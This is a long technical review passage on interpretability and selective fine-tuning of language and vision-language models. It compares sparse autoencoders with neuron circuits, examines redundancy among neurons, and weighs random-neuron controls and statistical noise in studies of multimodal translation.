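### What sparse autoencoders offer

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on a model's activations. In the basic version, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes, it turns an activation vector x into a much longer list f and then reconstructs x from it:

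$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises having many large entries in f. After training, only a few entries of f should be above zero for any input, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a variant that keeps only the K largest entries and sets the others to zero.

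In the example with two neurons, an ideal autoencoder would have three entries in f, one for each direction. For French text, f would be (0, 1, 0), and the reconstruction would be −0.5 and 0.87, the same as the original activations. A researcher could then switch off "French text" without affecting the other two features. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) argues that such features are preferable for this reason, because analyses of single neurons mix up several functions.

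Real autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied publicly available ones to Gemma 2 2B, a text-only model from Google. On their prompts, the autoencoders left 6% of the variance in the activations unexplained after the first layer and as much as 53% later in the network. Arora and colleagues add that autoencoders can split one feature into several.

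Knowing the directions doesn't remove the interference either. In the example, German text has a weight of −0.5 on the recovered value for French, only because the two share neurons. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining one answer to explaining how the model works in general.

### Six tasks, one circuit each?

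Li and Subramani measured the gap between one answer and a whole task. They looked for circuits, small sets of model parts that cause a given behaviour. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something, finding an object's colour in a passage, and answering an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The five models were text-only, had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, and came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

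For each task, they took 1,000 prompts and paired each with an altered version that has a different answer, such as a sum with different numbers. They scored every unit by how much it contributes to the right answer. Their main method, EAP-IG, multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two prompts by the average slope of the model's score for the right answer, measured at five points between the prompts. Averaging reduces a weakness of the Taylor score, which uses the slope at only one point. In the earlier example with a loss of (h − 2)², averaging over five points between 0 and 2 gives 4.8, which is much closer to the true effect of 4 than either version of the Taylor score.

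The 10% of units with the highest scores form the circuit for that prompt. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of its 1,000 prompt circuits. Li and Subramani built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and, separately, from single MLP neurons. They repeated both analyses with a second scoring method, RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as linear when it calculates gradients.

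| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost compared with random units, as a share of the original | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Extra accuracy lost compared with other tasks' circuits, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

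Different prompts for the same task use almost entirely different neurons. If 10% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B are selected for each prompt, that is about 23,000 neurons. A share of 3.9% would mean that only about 900 of them belong to the task's circuit, which consists of neurons that appear in at least half of the prompts. When Li and Subramani raised that threshold to 85%, the share fell to practically zero.

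But the few neurons that do recur are important. Switching them off reduced accuracy more than switching off equally many random neurons did, and the difference was about half the original accuracy. It also hurt performance on their own task far more than switching off another task's neurons did. The neuron circuits of different tasks barely overlapped, except for those of the two sets of science questions.

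Components have the opposite problem. They recur from prompt to prompt, but under EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. For Gemma 2 2B, the high consistency was nearly inevitable. Each circuit contains 24 of the model's 234 components, and for addition, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two addition circuits must be nearly the same.

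The results also depend on how researchers score the neurons. For the same task, the neuron circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had a Jaccard index (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of only 0.16. If the two sets were the same size, they would share about 28% of their neurons. So even if a task has characteristic neurons, a list made with one method may miss most of those on a list made with another.

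If superposition were the main reason neurons recur so rarely, circuits made of autoencoder features should be much more consistent. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B. On average, 17.3% of a prompt's features belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9.4% of its neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where the share was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Features were no more specific to their tasks than neurons. Larger autoencoders didn't make the features more consistent on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them. They tested only one model, and its autoencoders are imperfect, but the results suggest that the low consistency has more to do with the tasks than with the choice of unit.

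The sentences about two people show how this could happen. In each, one person gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Switching off the 256 features that recur in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but switching off each prompt's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name vary between sentences.

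MNAFT could have the same problem. It averages each neuron's score over all the tokens of 100 test items, which favours neurons that matter for every item. Those may well respond to the wording of the instruction or the style of the pictures, and the neurons for a particular German word would score low because few of the pictures contain it. But the neurons in Li and Subramani's circuits were specific to their tasks even after similar pooling, so a method like MNAFT could still find neurons that matter more for one translation task than for another.

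### Neurons as a basis for circuits

Arora and colleagues defend the neuron as a unit, arguing that autoencoders looked better than neurons in earlier work partly because the comparison was unfair. Earlier studies used the entries of an MLP block's output vector as their "neurons", while Arora and colleagues used the activations h_i. Since the activation function applies to each h_i separately, there is reason to expect training to align features with these units rather than with the output entries, each of which mixes many neurons. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

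The main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Arora and colleagues measured the difference m between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb form. They kept a circuit C active, set all other units to their average activation, and calculated how much of the original difference remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

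Here m(∅) is the difference when every unit has its average activation. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Of the model's more than 450,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave almost perfect faithfulness. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues count a neuron at two words as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

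This is a strong result for a narrow behaviour. The test sentences follow four templates, and setting neurons to their averages preserves whatever the sentences have in common. The 200 neurons therefore explain how the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, but not how it produces an English sentence.

They also traced a two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 by hand, in six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of the 50 questions of this kind, changing a single neuron was enough to make the model answer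 with the state instead of its capital.

None of this refutes superposition. A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for one behaviour, but the same neurons may take part in many others. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes this for arithmetic, where single neurons may take part in several shortcuts. Arora and colleagues show that neurons can be as good a unit as autoencoder features for describing a single behaviour.

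Their result is also compatible with the low consistency that Li and Subramani found. Every test sentence about agreement requires the same decision, whereas each science question requires different facts. Translating the text in a picture is a broad task, probably closer to answering science questions.

### The neurons for words after "an"

Arora and colleagues chose the behaviours in advance, whereas Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together, without specifying what the groups should do. They ran 10 million prompts through the model and, for each one, recorded the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next word. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups of up to 128 neurons. They tested these groups on another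 10 million prompts.

The six neurons that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an" are one of these groups. A group has to pass three tests on a given prompt:

- **Necessity.** Switching off the group must change the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency.** Keeping the group and switching off the other neurons in its layers, apart from a few that are active on almost any text, must change the prediction by at most 0.2.
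- **Necessity of the layers.** Switching off the group and the other neurons together must also change the prediction by at least 0.7.

The last test is needed because any group of neurons would seem sufficient if the neurons in those layers didn't affect the prediction. Switching off only the six "an" neurons changed the prediction more (a median divergence of 4.99) than switching off almost all the neurons in their layers (3.15). Perhaps some of the other neurons make different words more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

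The group is also very specific. It passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of those ended in "an".

To see what each of the six neurons contributes, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts. They kept the other neurons in the six layers switched off, again except for those that are almost always active. The table shows some of the results.

| Members of the group left on | Mean KL divergence |
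|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect when it is the only one left, but removing it from the full group of six makes almost no difference, because several different pairs of neurons can produce nearly all of the effect.

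This kind of redundancy would also complicate selective fine-tuning. Suppose a new task required the model to stop favouring vowels after "an", and the gradient mask allowed only one of the six neurons to change. The other five would keep producing the old behaviour, and the trained neuron would have to outweigh them.

Some groups are less redundant. In a group of seven neurons that copy a name from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

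### What a coverage of 10.3% means

Shilov and colleagues could explain something about the model's prediction on 10.3% of the new prompts, meaning that at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. For 8.7% of prompts, a group passed them across at least four layers together, and for 3.3%, across at least twelve.

A prompt counts toward the 10% even if the group of neurons accounts only for what a single layer contributes to a single word, so the figure does not mean that small groups explain 10% of what the model does. Some prompts also count by chance. In a smaller run, Shilov and colleagues shuffled the neurons between groups, keeping each group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones.

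The 10.3% figure also doesn't mean that the other 90% of predictions depend on large numbers of neurons. The search covered only the last token of each prompt, and it could miss groups whose behaviour was rare in the data. It also placed each neuron in only one group at a time, although Shilov and colleagues ran it at six levels of detail, which allows some overlap. They therefore don't treat 10.3% as an upper limit.

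Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort the groups by function. Groups for common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 31% of the prompts that the sorted groups explained, and groups that suppress or promote a particular word accounted for another 20%. Groups for retrieval and computation accounted for only 3%. Small, reusable groups of neurons clearly exist, but most of those found so far do something much simpler than a task like translating a sentence.

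The same study gives a reason for caution about methods that select neurons by how active they are. Scores that multiplied activation by gradient, as the Taylor score does, gave the best coverage, at 9.9%. Three scores based on activation alone reached only 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled groups.

### Addition neurons shared by several tasks

One of the best-understood groups carries out a computation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February, rather than counting around a circle of twelve months. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours of the day.

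The addition takes place mainly in layer 18, and mostly in 28 of that layer's 14,336 neurons. Switching off those 28 lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer lowered it only to 86%.

Each neuron belongs to a cluster that tracks only the sum's remainder when divided by a certain period, such as 2, 5 or 10, so no single neuron computes the sum. For 18 + 4, the period-2 cluster indicates that the answer is even, and the period-5 cluster indicates that it leaves a remainder of 2. Within a cluster, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector whose angle represents the remainder. Switching off only the two period-2 neurons shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity.

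This result supports parts of both positions. The computation does depend on a few identifiable neurons, but the quantity that they compute is a direction in the residual stream, to which several of them contribute. Feucht and colleagues also needed directions to find the neurons. They first located the part of the residual stream that carries the answer and then chose the neurons whose output weights point into it. (Shilov and colleagues later showed that this step isn't always necessary. Their influence score alone placed 17 of the 28 among its top 40 neurons in that layer for sums, and for weekdays it found 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had identified.)

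These neurons add numbers, though a researcher who studied only questions about months could easily have called them "month neurons" and concluded that they hold the model's knowledge of the calendar. Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal state from questions about months into ordinary sums, and the model output numbers, never months. This worked even for many questions that the model had got wrong. For example, when the question is which month comes twenty months after October, the model may compute 30 correctly and then fail to convert it into a month. The neurons are necessary for the task, but the knowledge of which month has which number is stored elsewhere.

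These neurons would be equally hard to class as general or specific. They would look general in a comparison of months, weekdays and hours, but specific in a comparison of arithmetic with translation. MNAFT compares six translation tasks, so its labels describe differences between those six, not what the neurons compute.

### From text to pictures

Li and Subramani, Arora and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues, and Feucht and colleagues all studied text-only models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, though Shilov and colleagues mention evidence from Tigges and colleagues that neuron computation is also sparse in a 35-billion-parameter model. The findings of these four studies may well apply to the language part of a multimodal model, which has the same kind of MLP blocks and often starts as a text-only model. The "an" neurons, for instance, would be just as useful when the model is describing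 a picture.

There is less reason to expect the same in the image encoder, or at the positions in the language model that hold image patches. The tests measure how a neuron affects the next word, usually at the last position of the prompt. The information in a picture is spread over hundreds of patch vectors, and a neuron that helps recognise a printed letter may be active at only a few of them. A translation also has many words, and each may depend on different neurons.

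Recent work on multimodal models often assumes that single neurons mix too many concepts to be useful. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) calls the internal representations of vision-language models highly entangled and argues on that basis for studying features instead. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* uses autoencoders to study how features change when a language model learns to handle images. A similar study of MNAFT could show whether its training changes existing features or adds new ones. But Arora and colleagues' results are a reason to compare such features with MLP activations before giving up on neurons.

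In Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images, Cavus and colleagues found that most of the neurons they selected as predictors of false answers were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selected set. This resembles the redundancy of the "an" neurons, although a strong correlation doesn't prove that one neuron can replace another.

The consistency test would be easy to run on picture translation. Instead of averaging the importance scores, Li and colleagues could list the highest-scoring neurons for each picture and count how many recur in at least half the pictures for that task. If about 4% did, a single list of neurons for German-to-English translation would describe hardly any individual translation. A much higher share would suggest that translating pictures depends on a common set of neurons. Repeating the test with the same sentences on different backgrounds would show whether those neurons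 respond to the language or to the style of the picture.

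## Does it matter which neurons are trained?

Researchers can test whether choosing neurons helps by comparing the selected neurons with a matched random set, even if they don't know whether the neuron is the right unit. Li and colleagues did not make this comparison for MNAFT, but other groups have compared selected neurons with random ones, with mixed results.

If fine-tuning random neurons worked as well as fine-tuning the selected ones, the success of fine-tuning the selected neurons would no longer be evidence that they hold the task's knowledge. They might still hold it, because training random neurons can teach the model to use knowledge in the frozen ones.

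If the selected neurons hold the task's knowledge, training them should work clearly better than training random ones, even after careful tuning. If they are only a convenient place to make a change, their lead should shrink once each set has a suitable learning rate and enough neurons. Superposition also predicts that large random sets will catch up, because each feature involves many neurons, and that changing even well-chosen neurons will disturb other abilities.

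### What a fair control needs

*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) already compared training language-specific neurons on a few hundred documents with training an equal number of random neurons. A random control also needs to match the number of neurons in each layer, because changes to some layers matter more than changes to others. Gurgurov and colleagues did not match their random neurons to their language neurons by layer, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets.

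A fair test also needs several random sets, since some will be better than others by luck. If b out of n random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the usual estimate of the probability that a random set would rank so high is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

With one random set, p can't be lower than 0.5, however large the gap. It takes 19 sets to reach 0.05.

*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) shows what a fuller comparison can reveal. A diagnostic ranked seven groups of layers in a classifier, and correcting the three groups it selected reduced errors. An earlier version of the paper treated this as evidence that the diagnostic selects the right layers. The researchers then tried all 35 possible sets of three groups, and the diagnostic's choice came 11th (p = 0.31). The ranking had some value, since sets that included the top-ranked group fixed 6.2 errors on average, while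 the others added 1.4. But the group ranked sixth was in all three of the best sets.

The data used for selection must also be separate from the test data. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) used activity in one layer of Qwen 3.5 27B to predict two measures of a planning problem's difficulty. (The paper's 5,120 "neurons" are probably entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.) In the first analysis, 50 selected units gave smaller errors than the whole layer, 0.79 against 1.98 on one measure and 2.53 against 3.65 on the other, but the paper did not document whether the selection had excluded the test examples. When the researchers repeated the selection using only the training examples in each round, the whole layer predicted both measures better.

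Finally, each set needs its own learning rate. Leng and Xiong gained very little from training random neurons, while Xu and Zhang matched full fine-tuning by training random weights at an unusually high learning rate. The two studies also used different tasks and kinds of weights, but an unsuitable learning rate could explain much of the difference in results.

Even the way training is implemented can affect the results. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of training the same share of the weights in LLaMA-7B, tuning the learning rate for each. One masks the gradients of all weights except the chosen ones. The other freezes every original weight and adds a trainable correction to the chosen ones. The two are mathematically equivalent if the chosen weights are the same, but the version with corrections scored about 14 points higher on common-sense questions when about 10% of the weights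 were trainable. Rounding may be the reason, because the models used a 16-bit number format, in which a small change to a large weight can be rounded away. A separate correction that starts at zero can store that change.

### Teaching a language model to handle images

Jin and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in a multimodal model. They joined Qwen3-4B, a text-only model with about 4 billion parameters, to an image encoder. They first trained only the connector between the two, then trained the encoder, connector and language model together on 780,000 examples of instructions with pictures. They wanted to teach the model about images without damaging its existing text abilities.

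Before the second stage, they used responses to text and images to sort the language model's neurons into the four groups described earlier. They froze the language neurons (about 20%) and let the multimodal neurons (20%) and reserve neurons (15%) change freely. The shared neurons (45%) could also change, but the loss included a penalty for it:

$$R = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shared}} \Big[\lambda_{\text{in}}\,\lVert w_i - w_i^0 \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{out}}\big(1 - \cos(v_i, v_i^0)\big)\Big]$$

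Here w_i and v_i are a neuron's input and output weights, the superscript 0 marks their values before this training, and both λs are 0.1. The first term limits how far the input weights move. The second limits how much the output weights change direction, but lets them grow or shrink.

In the random control, the four groups keep their sizes, but neurons are assigned to them at random. The table gives average scores on language and image tests, both for three tests of each kind and for the full list.

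| Treatment of the language model's neurons | Language, 3 tests | Images, 3 tests | Language, 11 tests | Images, 5 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected roles | 54.41 | 72.73 | 49.06 | 61.05 |
| Selected, same proportions in every layer | 53.78 | 72.23 | 47.75 | 60.26 |
| Random roles | 50.34 | 70.60 | 46.84 | 59.92 |
| All updated freely | 49.58 | 72.12 | 43.92 | 60.98 |
| All updated with the penalty | 53.27 | 70.79 | 47.85 | 59.77 |
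| All frozen | 55.60 | 69.55 | 49.48 | 58.61 |

On the full lists, the selected roles beat the random ones by 2.2 points on language and 1.1 on images, and were ahead on 10 of the 11 language tests and 4 of the 5 image tests. The 4.1-point gap on the short language list is less representative because most of it comes from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. The original model scored only 13.2 on bAbI, the selected roles 10.7 and the random roles 1.9. Without bAbI and DROP, a reading test with another large gap, the average lead on the other nine language tests is 1.1 points.

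Jin and colleagues seem to have tried only one random assignment of roles, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between assignments. They also repeated the selection with between 512 and 4,096 examples of each kind, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The averages varied by at most 0.5 points on language and 0.4 on images, less than the lead over random roles. But they appear to have used the same learning rate throughout, and a different rate might have suited the random roles better.

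The selected roles scored 5.1 points higher on language than updating all neurons freely, but only 0.1 higher on images, so their advantage was almost entirely in protecting old abilities. Random roles gained 2.9 points on language, more than half as much, so much of the protection came from limiting how far the model could change. On the short list, however, random roles account for only 0.8 of the 4.8 points gained.

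The groups are so large that the random control shares a lot with the selected version. With these proportions, about 30% of neurons get the same role in both by chance:

$$0.20^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.45^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.31$$

The comparison may therefore understate how much the choice matters. We can also infer little from it about methods that train only 1% of the neurons, because here about 35% could change freely and another 45% could change under the penalty.

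Jin and colleagues changed the treatment of one group of neurons at a time, and the results give some support to the groups' proposed roles. When they let the language neurons change, the average language score fell from 49.1 to 47.1, and the average image score did not improve. Freezing the multimodal neurons lowered the average image score from 61.1 to 59.6, while freezing the reserve neurons lowered it only to 60.5. But the groups differ in size, and Jin and colleagues did not test freezing the same number of random neurons.

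With all neurons frozen, the model's image average was only 2.4 points lower than when the selected roles were trained, so most of what it learned about images did not require changes to the language model's neurons. However, its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks without pictures, rose from 47.8 to 53.6. That score should have stayed the same if the whole language model had been frozen. Unless the evaluation changed, some other part of the language model was still being trained, probably the attention blocks.

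The method also improved the average language scores of five other language models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, by 2.6 to 5.2 points over updating everything. However, these experiments had no control with randomly chosen neurons.

### When the attention blocks do the learning

The clearest result against selection also involves training attention blocks. Mondal and colleagues wanted to improve a model's performance in languages for which they had no training examples of the task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 English examples of XNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. In every version, they trained the attention blocks with LoRA, along with the layer that outputs the classification. The versions in the table differ only in which MLP neurons the researchers also trained.

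| MLP neurons also trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English neurons | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Neurons for the test language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
| 10 random neurons per layer | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

These language neurons come from the entropy rule. The researchers' own percentile rule gave results within 0.2 points of the entropy rule's. For Mistral Nemo, they report results for random neurons but not for language neurons.

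Mondal and colleagues suggest that the results are similar because LoRA on the attention blocks was already enough to learn the task. The first row supports this explanation, since training no MLP neurons did as well as any other version. But this also makes the experiment a weak test of selection, because good and bad choices of neurons will look the same if training neurons doesn't help.

Two details of the design also made success unlikely. The training examples were all in English, and a neuron specific to Urdu is by definition seldom active on English text, so its output weights get little gradient. The learning rate for this task was only 0.000001, a hundredth of the rate Gurgurov and colleagues used for their language neurons, so the neurons may have changed very little. The random set was not matched by layer either, since it had 10 neurons in every layer (320 in total), while the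 language neurons were concentrated in the upper layers.

Gurgurov and colleagues point to other differences between Mondal and colleagues' experiment and their own, which was more successful. They trained the neurons' weights directly instead of through LoRA, and they regard the three languages Mondal's group tested as well represented in training data. They also trained on text in the target language, which gives neurons specific to that language far more to learn from.

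In another experiment, Mondal and colleagues changed neurons' activations while the model was answering, without training them. This seldom helped. In Mistral Nemo, setting the Hindi neurons to their 90th-percentile activation lowered Hindi accuracy from 76.1% to 66.9%. The researchers infer that these neurons also carry information the task needs, so overwriting them does harm. That fits the view that neurons have several functions, although an unusually high activation could also lower accuracy in other ways.

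### How many neurons are in the set

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which weights to train. All four did about equally well, possibly because each let every neuron in the adapted matrices change. Training one input weight per neuron, or 0.02% of LLaMA-7B's weights, gave an average score of 80.0% on eight common-sense tests, while LoRA had reached 74.7% with about 40 times as many trainable parameters. It would be surprising for such a small, widely spread change to work this well if only a few neurons mattered for the task.

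The best-designed random control is in a study of prediction rather than training. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) tested whether neuron activations can be used to predict that a model is about to give a false answer. They used text-only versions of Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of the model's standard prompt template, after the question and just before the answer. They scored each neuron by the difference in its average activation between questions the model went on to answer truthfully and those it answered falsely. A simple classifier then used the selected neurons to predict which answers would be false.

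The neurons were selected using one set of factual questions and tested on two others, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. For each set size from 4 to 256 neurons, 250 random sets were also drawn, with the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set.

On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the average for randomly chosen neurons in all three models at every set size, and their lead was largest in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, the selected neurons were ahead in Mistral only in sets of up to 64, slightly ahead in Llama in sets of up to 128, and never ahead in Qwen. The benefit of selection therefore depended on the questions, the model and the number of neurons.

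A simple calculation shows why size matters. Suppose that 2% of neurons carry a useful signal. A random set of n neurons includes at least one of them with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{\,n}$$

This is 8% for 4 neurons but 99% for 256. Selecting neurons helps when the set is too small to include useful ones by chance.

In larger sets, it can do slight harm. The next table compares sets of about 4,000 neurons, roughly 1% of each model, on the questions used to develop the method. Selection and testing used separate parts of the data. The score is AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen false answer as riskier than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5.

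| Neurons | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 sets | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| High variance but low scores | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The ranking measures something, because the lowest-scoring neurons were almost useless. But random sets, drawn from all layers without matching, did slightly better than the top-ranked neurons in all three models. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many of the top neurons, which are mostly in the later layers, carry overlapping information. A ranking that scores each neuron separately can't detect this overlap. If ten neurons carry the same signal, it may select all ten and leave out a weaker neuron that would add something new.

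MNAFT also scores each neuron separately, so it too could select redundant neurons. But a neuron that is useful for predicting an outcome isn't necessarily a good one to train, because a classifier only uses the activations as input, whereas training changes what the neurons do.

### New skills and old abilities

In the two training experiments where selection helped, it helped more with keeping old abilities than with learning new ones. The language neurons of Gurgurov and colleagues were safer to train than random ones but hardly better for learning to translate, and the selected roles of Jin and colleagues led by about twice as much on language as on images. A plausible reason is that many different sets of neurons can learn a new skill, while an existing ability depends on particular weights. A large random set will almost certainly include some of those weights, and training them may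 damage the ability.

The neurons that matter most for protecting a model's existing abilities are therefore the ones that a method does not train. If freezing language neurons preserves a model's ability with text, that is evidence that the model uses those neurons for text, but it is little evidence of where the model stores what it learns about images.

Old abilities can also be protected without selecting neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues tested IA³, which learns only about 500,000 scaling factors for a model's internal signals, and it left the average on general benchmarks practically unchanged. But it raised the average in the target languages by only 0.5 points, compared with 3.5 for training the language neurons. Selection was useful there because it allowed more learning for the same degree of protection. Training the language neurons also generally lowered the loss faster than training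 random ones, but both sets used the same learning rate, so larger gradients may explain part of that advantage.

MNAFT's results are therefore unusual. It probably trains a large share of the network, and its reported advantage is in a new skill, where the choice of neurons has made the least difference in other studies. Jin and colleagues found almost no difference on images between selective and full training (61.05 against 60.98), whereas MNAFT beat full fine-tuning by an average of 9.8 METEOR points. Without a random control, we can't tell how much of that lead comes from choosing the right neurons.

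## What training only language layers or only vision layers shows

Li and colleagues tested a coarser kind of selection, by module instead of by neuron. They trained the language layers with the vision layers frozen, and then the reverse. If one module held most of what the model needs for translating pictures, we might expect training that module to bring most of the improvement. The table gives METEOR first and BLEU second.

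| Trained part | ECOIT | OPUS-MIT-5M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 / 28.1 | 63.3 / 46.8 |
| Vision layers only | 57.3 / 38.2 | 65.9 / 50.8 |
| Language layers only | 58.7 / 42.3 | 66.5 / 51.0 |
| Both | 61.6 / 45.8 | 67.2 / 53.3 |

Training only the language layers raised METEOR by 13.9 points on ECOIT and 3.2 on OPUS-MIT-5M, while training only the vision layers raised it by 12.5 and 2.6. These small differences give little support to Li and colleagues' conclusion that most of the gain probably comes from the language layers, which they base on the fact that these layers produce the translated text. Training only the general neurons scored 51.8 on ECOIT, lower than training only the vision layers, although Li and colleagues call the vision-only result the lowest in this set of experiments.

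The gains from the two modules also overlap. On ECOIT, the separate gains add up to 26.4 METEOR points, but training both modules together gained only 16.8. Apparently, either module could have learned much of what the other did. By contrast, training general and specific neurons together in the same study gained more than the sum of their separate gains.

### How much chance could explain

With only 100 test items per score and no error bars, any estimate of the error needs an assumption. Assume that the METEOR scores of single items have a standard deviation s of 25 points, and that the two models' scores on the same item have a correlation ρ of 0.6, because some sentences are harder than others. If METEOR is an average over n items, the standard error of the difference between the models is

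$$\mathrm{SE} = s\,\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}} = 25\,\sqrt{\frac{0.8}{100}} \approx 2.2$$

The gaps of 1.4 and 0.6 points are then about 0.6 and 0.3 standard errors, and a gap usually has to reach two standard errors to count as evidence. More favourable assumptions (s = 15 and ρ = 0.8) reduce the standard error to 0.95 points, but the larger gap is still only 1.5 standard errors. Under the first set of assumptions, it would take about 1,000 items to detect a difference of 1.4 points.

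The 4.1-point gap in BLEU on ECOIT is the best evidence for the language layers. BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, so this formula doesn't apply, but an error of a few points would be normal with 100 sentences. The language layers are ahead in all four comparisons, but METEOR and BLEU score the same translations, so these amount to only two. None of this accounts for variation between training runs. By contrast, the 12.5-point gain from training only the vision layers on ECOIT is more than five standard errors, so that training almost certainly helped.

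The two modules also differ in size, with about 2.4 billion weights in the language model's neurons and about 0.4 billion in the image encoder's. If each condition trained every layer of its module, training the language layers gave a slightly larger gain but involved nearly six times as many weights. MNAFT normally trains only the highest-ranked layers, and it is unclear from the description whether these conditions did the same. The two modules may also have needed different learning rates.

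### Repairing a weak signal in either place

Even a large, reliable gap would not locate the skill, because the two modules work in sequence and a change in one can make up for a weakness in the other. Suppose a model has to distinguish the German letter ß from a capital B. Let s be 1 for ß and 0 for B. The encoder computes a feature f and the language model computes y from it:

$$f = e\,s + \text{noise}, \qquad y = l\,f$$

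The model writes ß if y is above 0.5. At first the encoder weight e is 0.2 and the language weight l is 1, so y is about 0.2 for ß and the model nearly always writes B. Training only l can raise it to 5, and training only e can raise it to 1. In both cases y is now about 1 for ß, and the model gets the letter right.

Training the encoder weight works better than training the language weight. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the model with the trained language weight is wrong 2.3% of the time, because raising l amplifies the noise along with the signal. The model with the trained encoder weight is practically never wrong. If e had been 0, the encoder would have produced the same output for both letters, and no value of l would have helped. Training the later module can therefore compensate for weak visual features but not for missing ones.

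Better image features can also help a language model whose weights don't change. *Llama 3.2 Vision 90B* is much larger than most models in this field, and according to Palacios and colleagues, its multimodal training updated only the encoder and the added layers that feed image features into the language model. *Efficient Few-Shot Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* gives a smaller-scale example, in which LLaVA answers a question correctly after only its image encoder is trained. The method changes only the encoder weights most sensitive to a few new examples, and it improved performance by up to 20% while losing about 1% on earlier knowledge.

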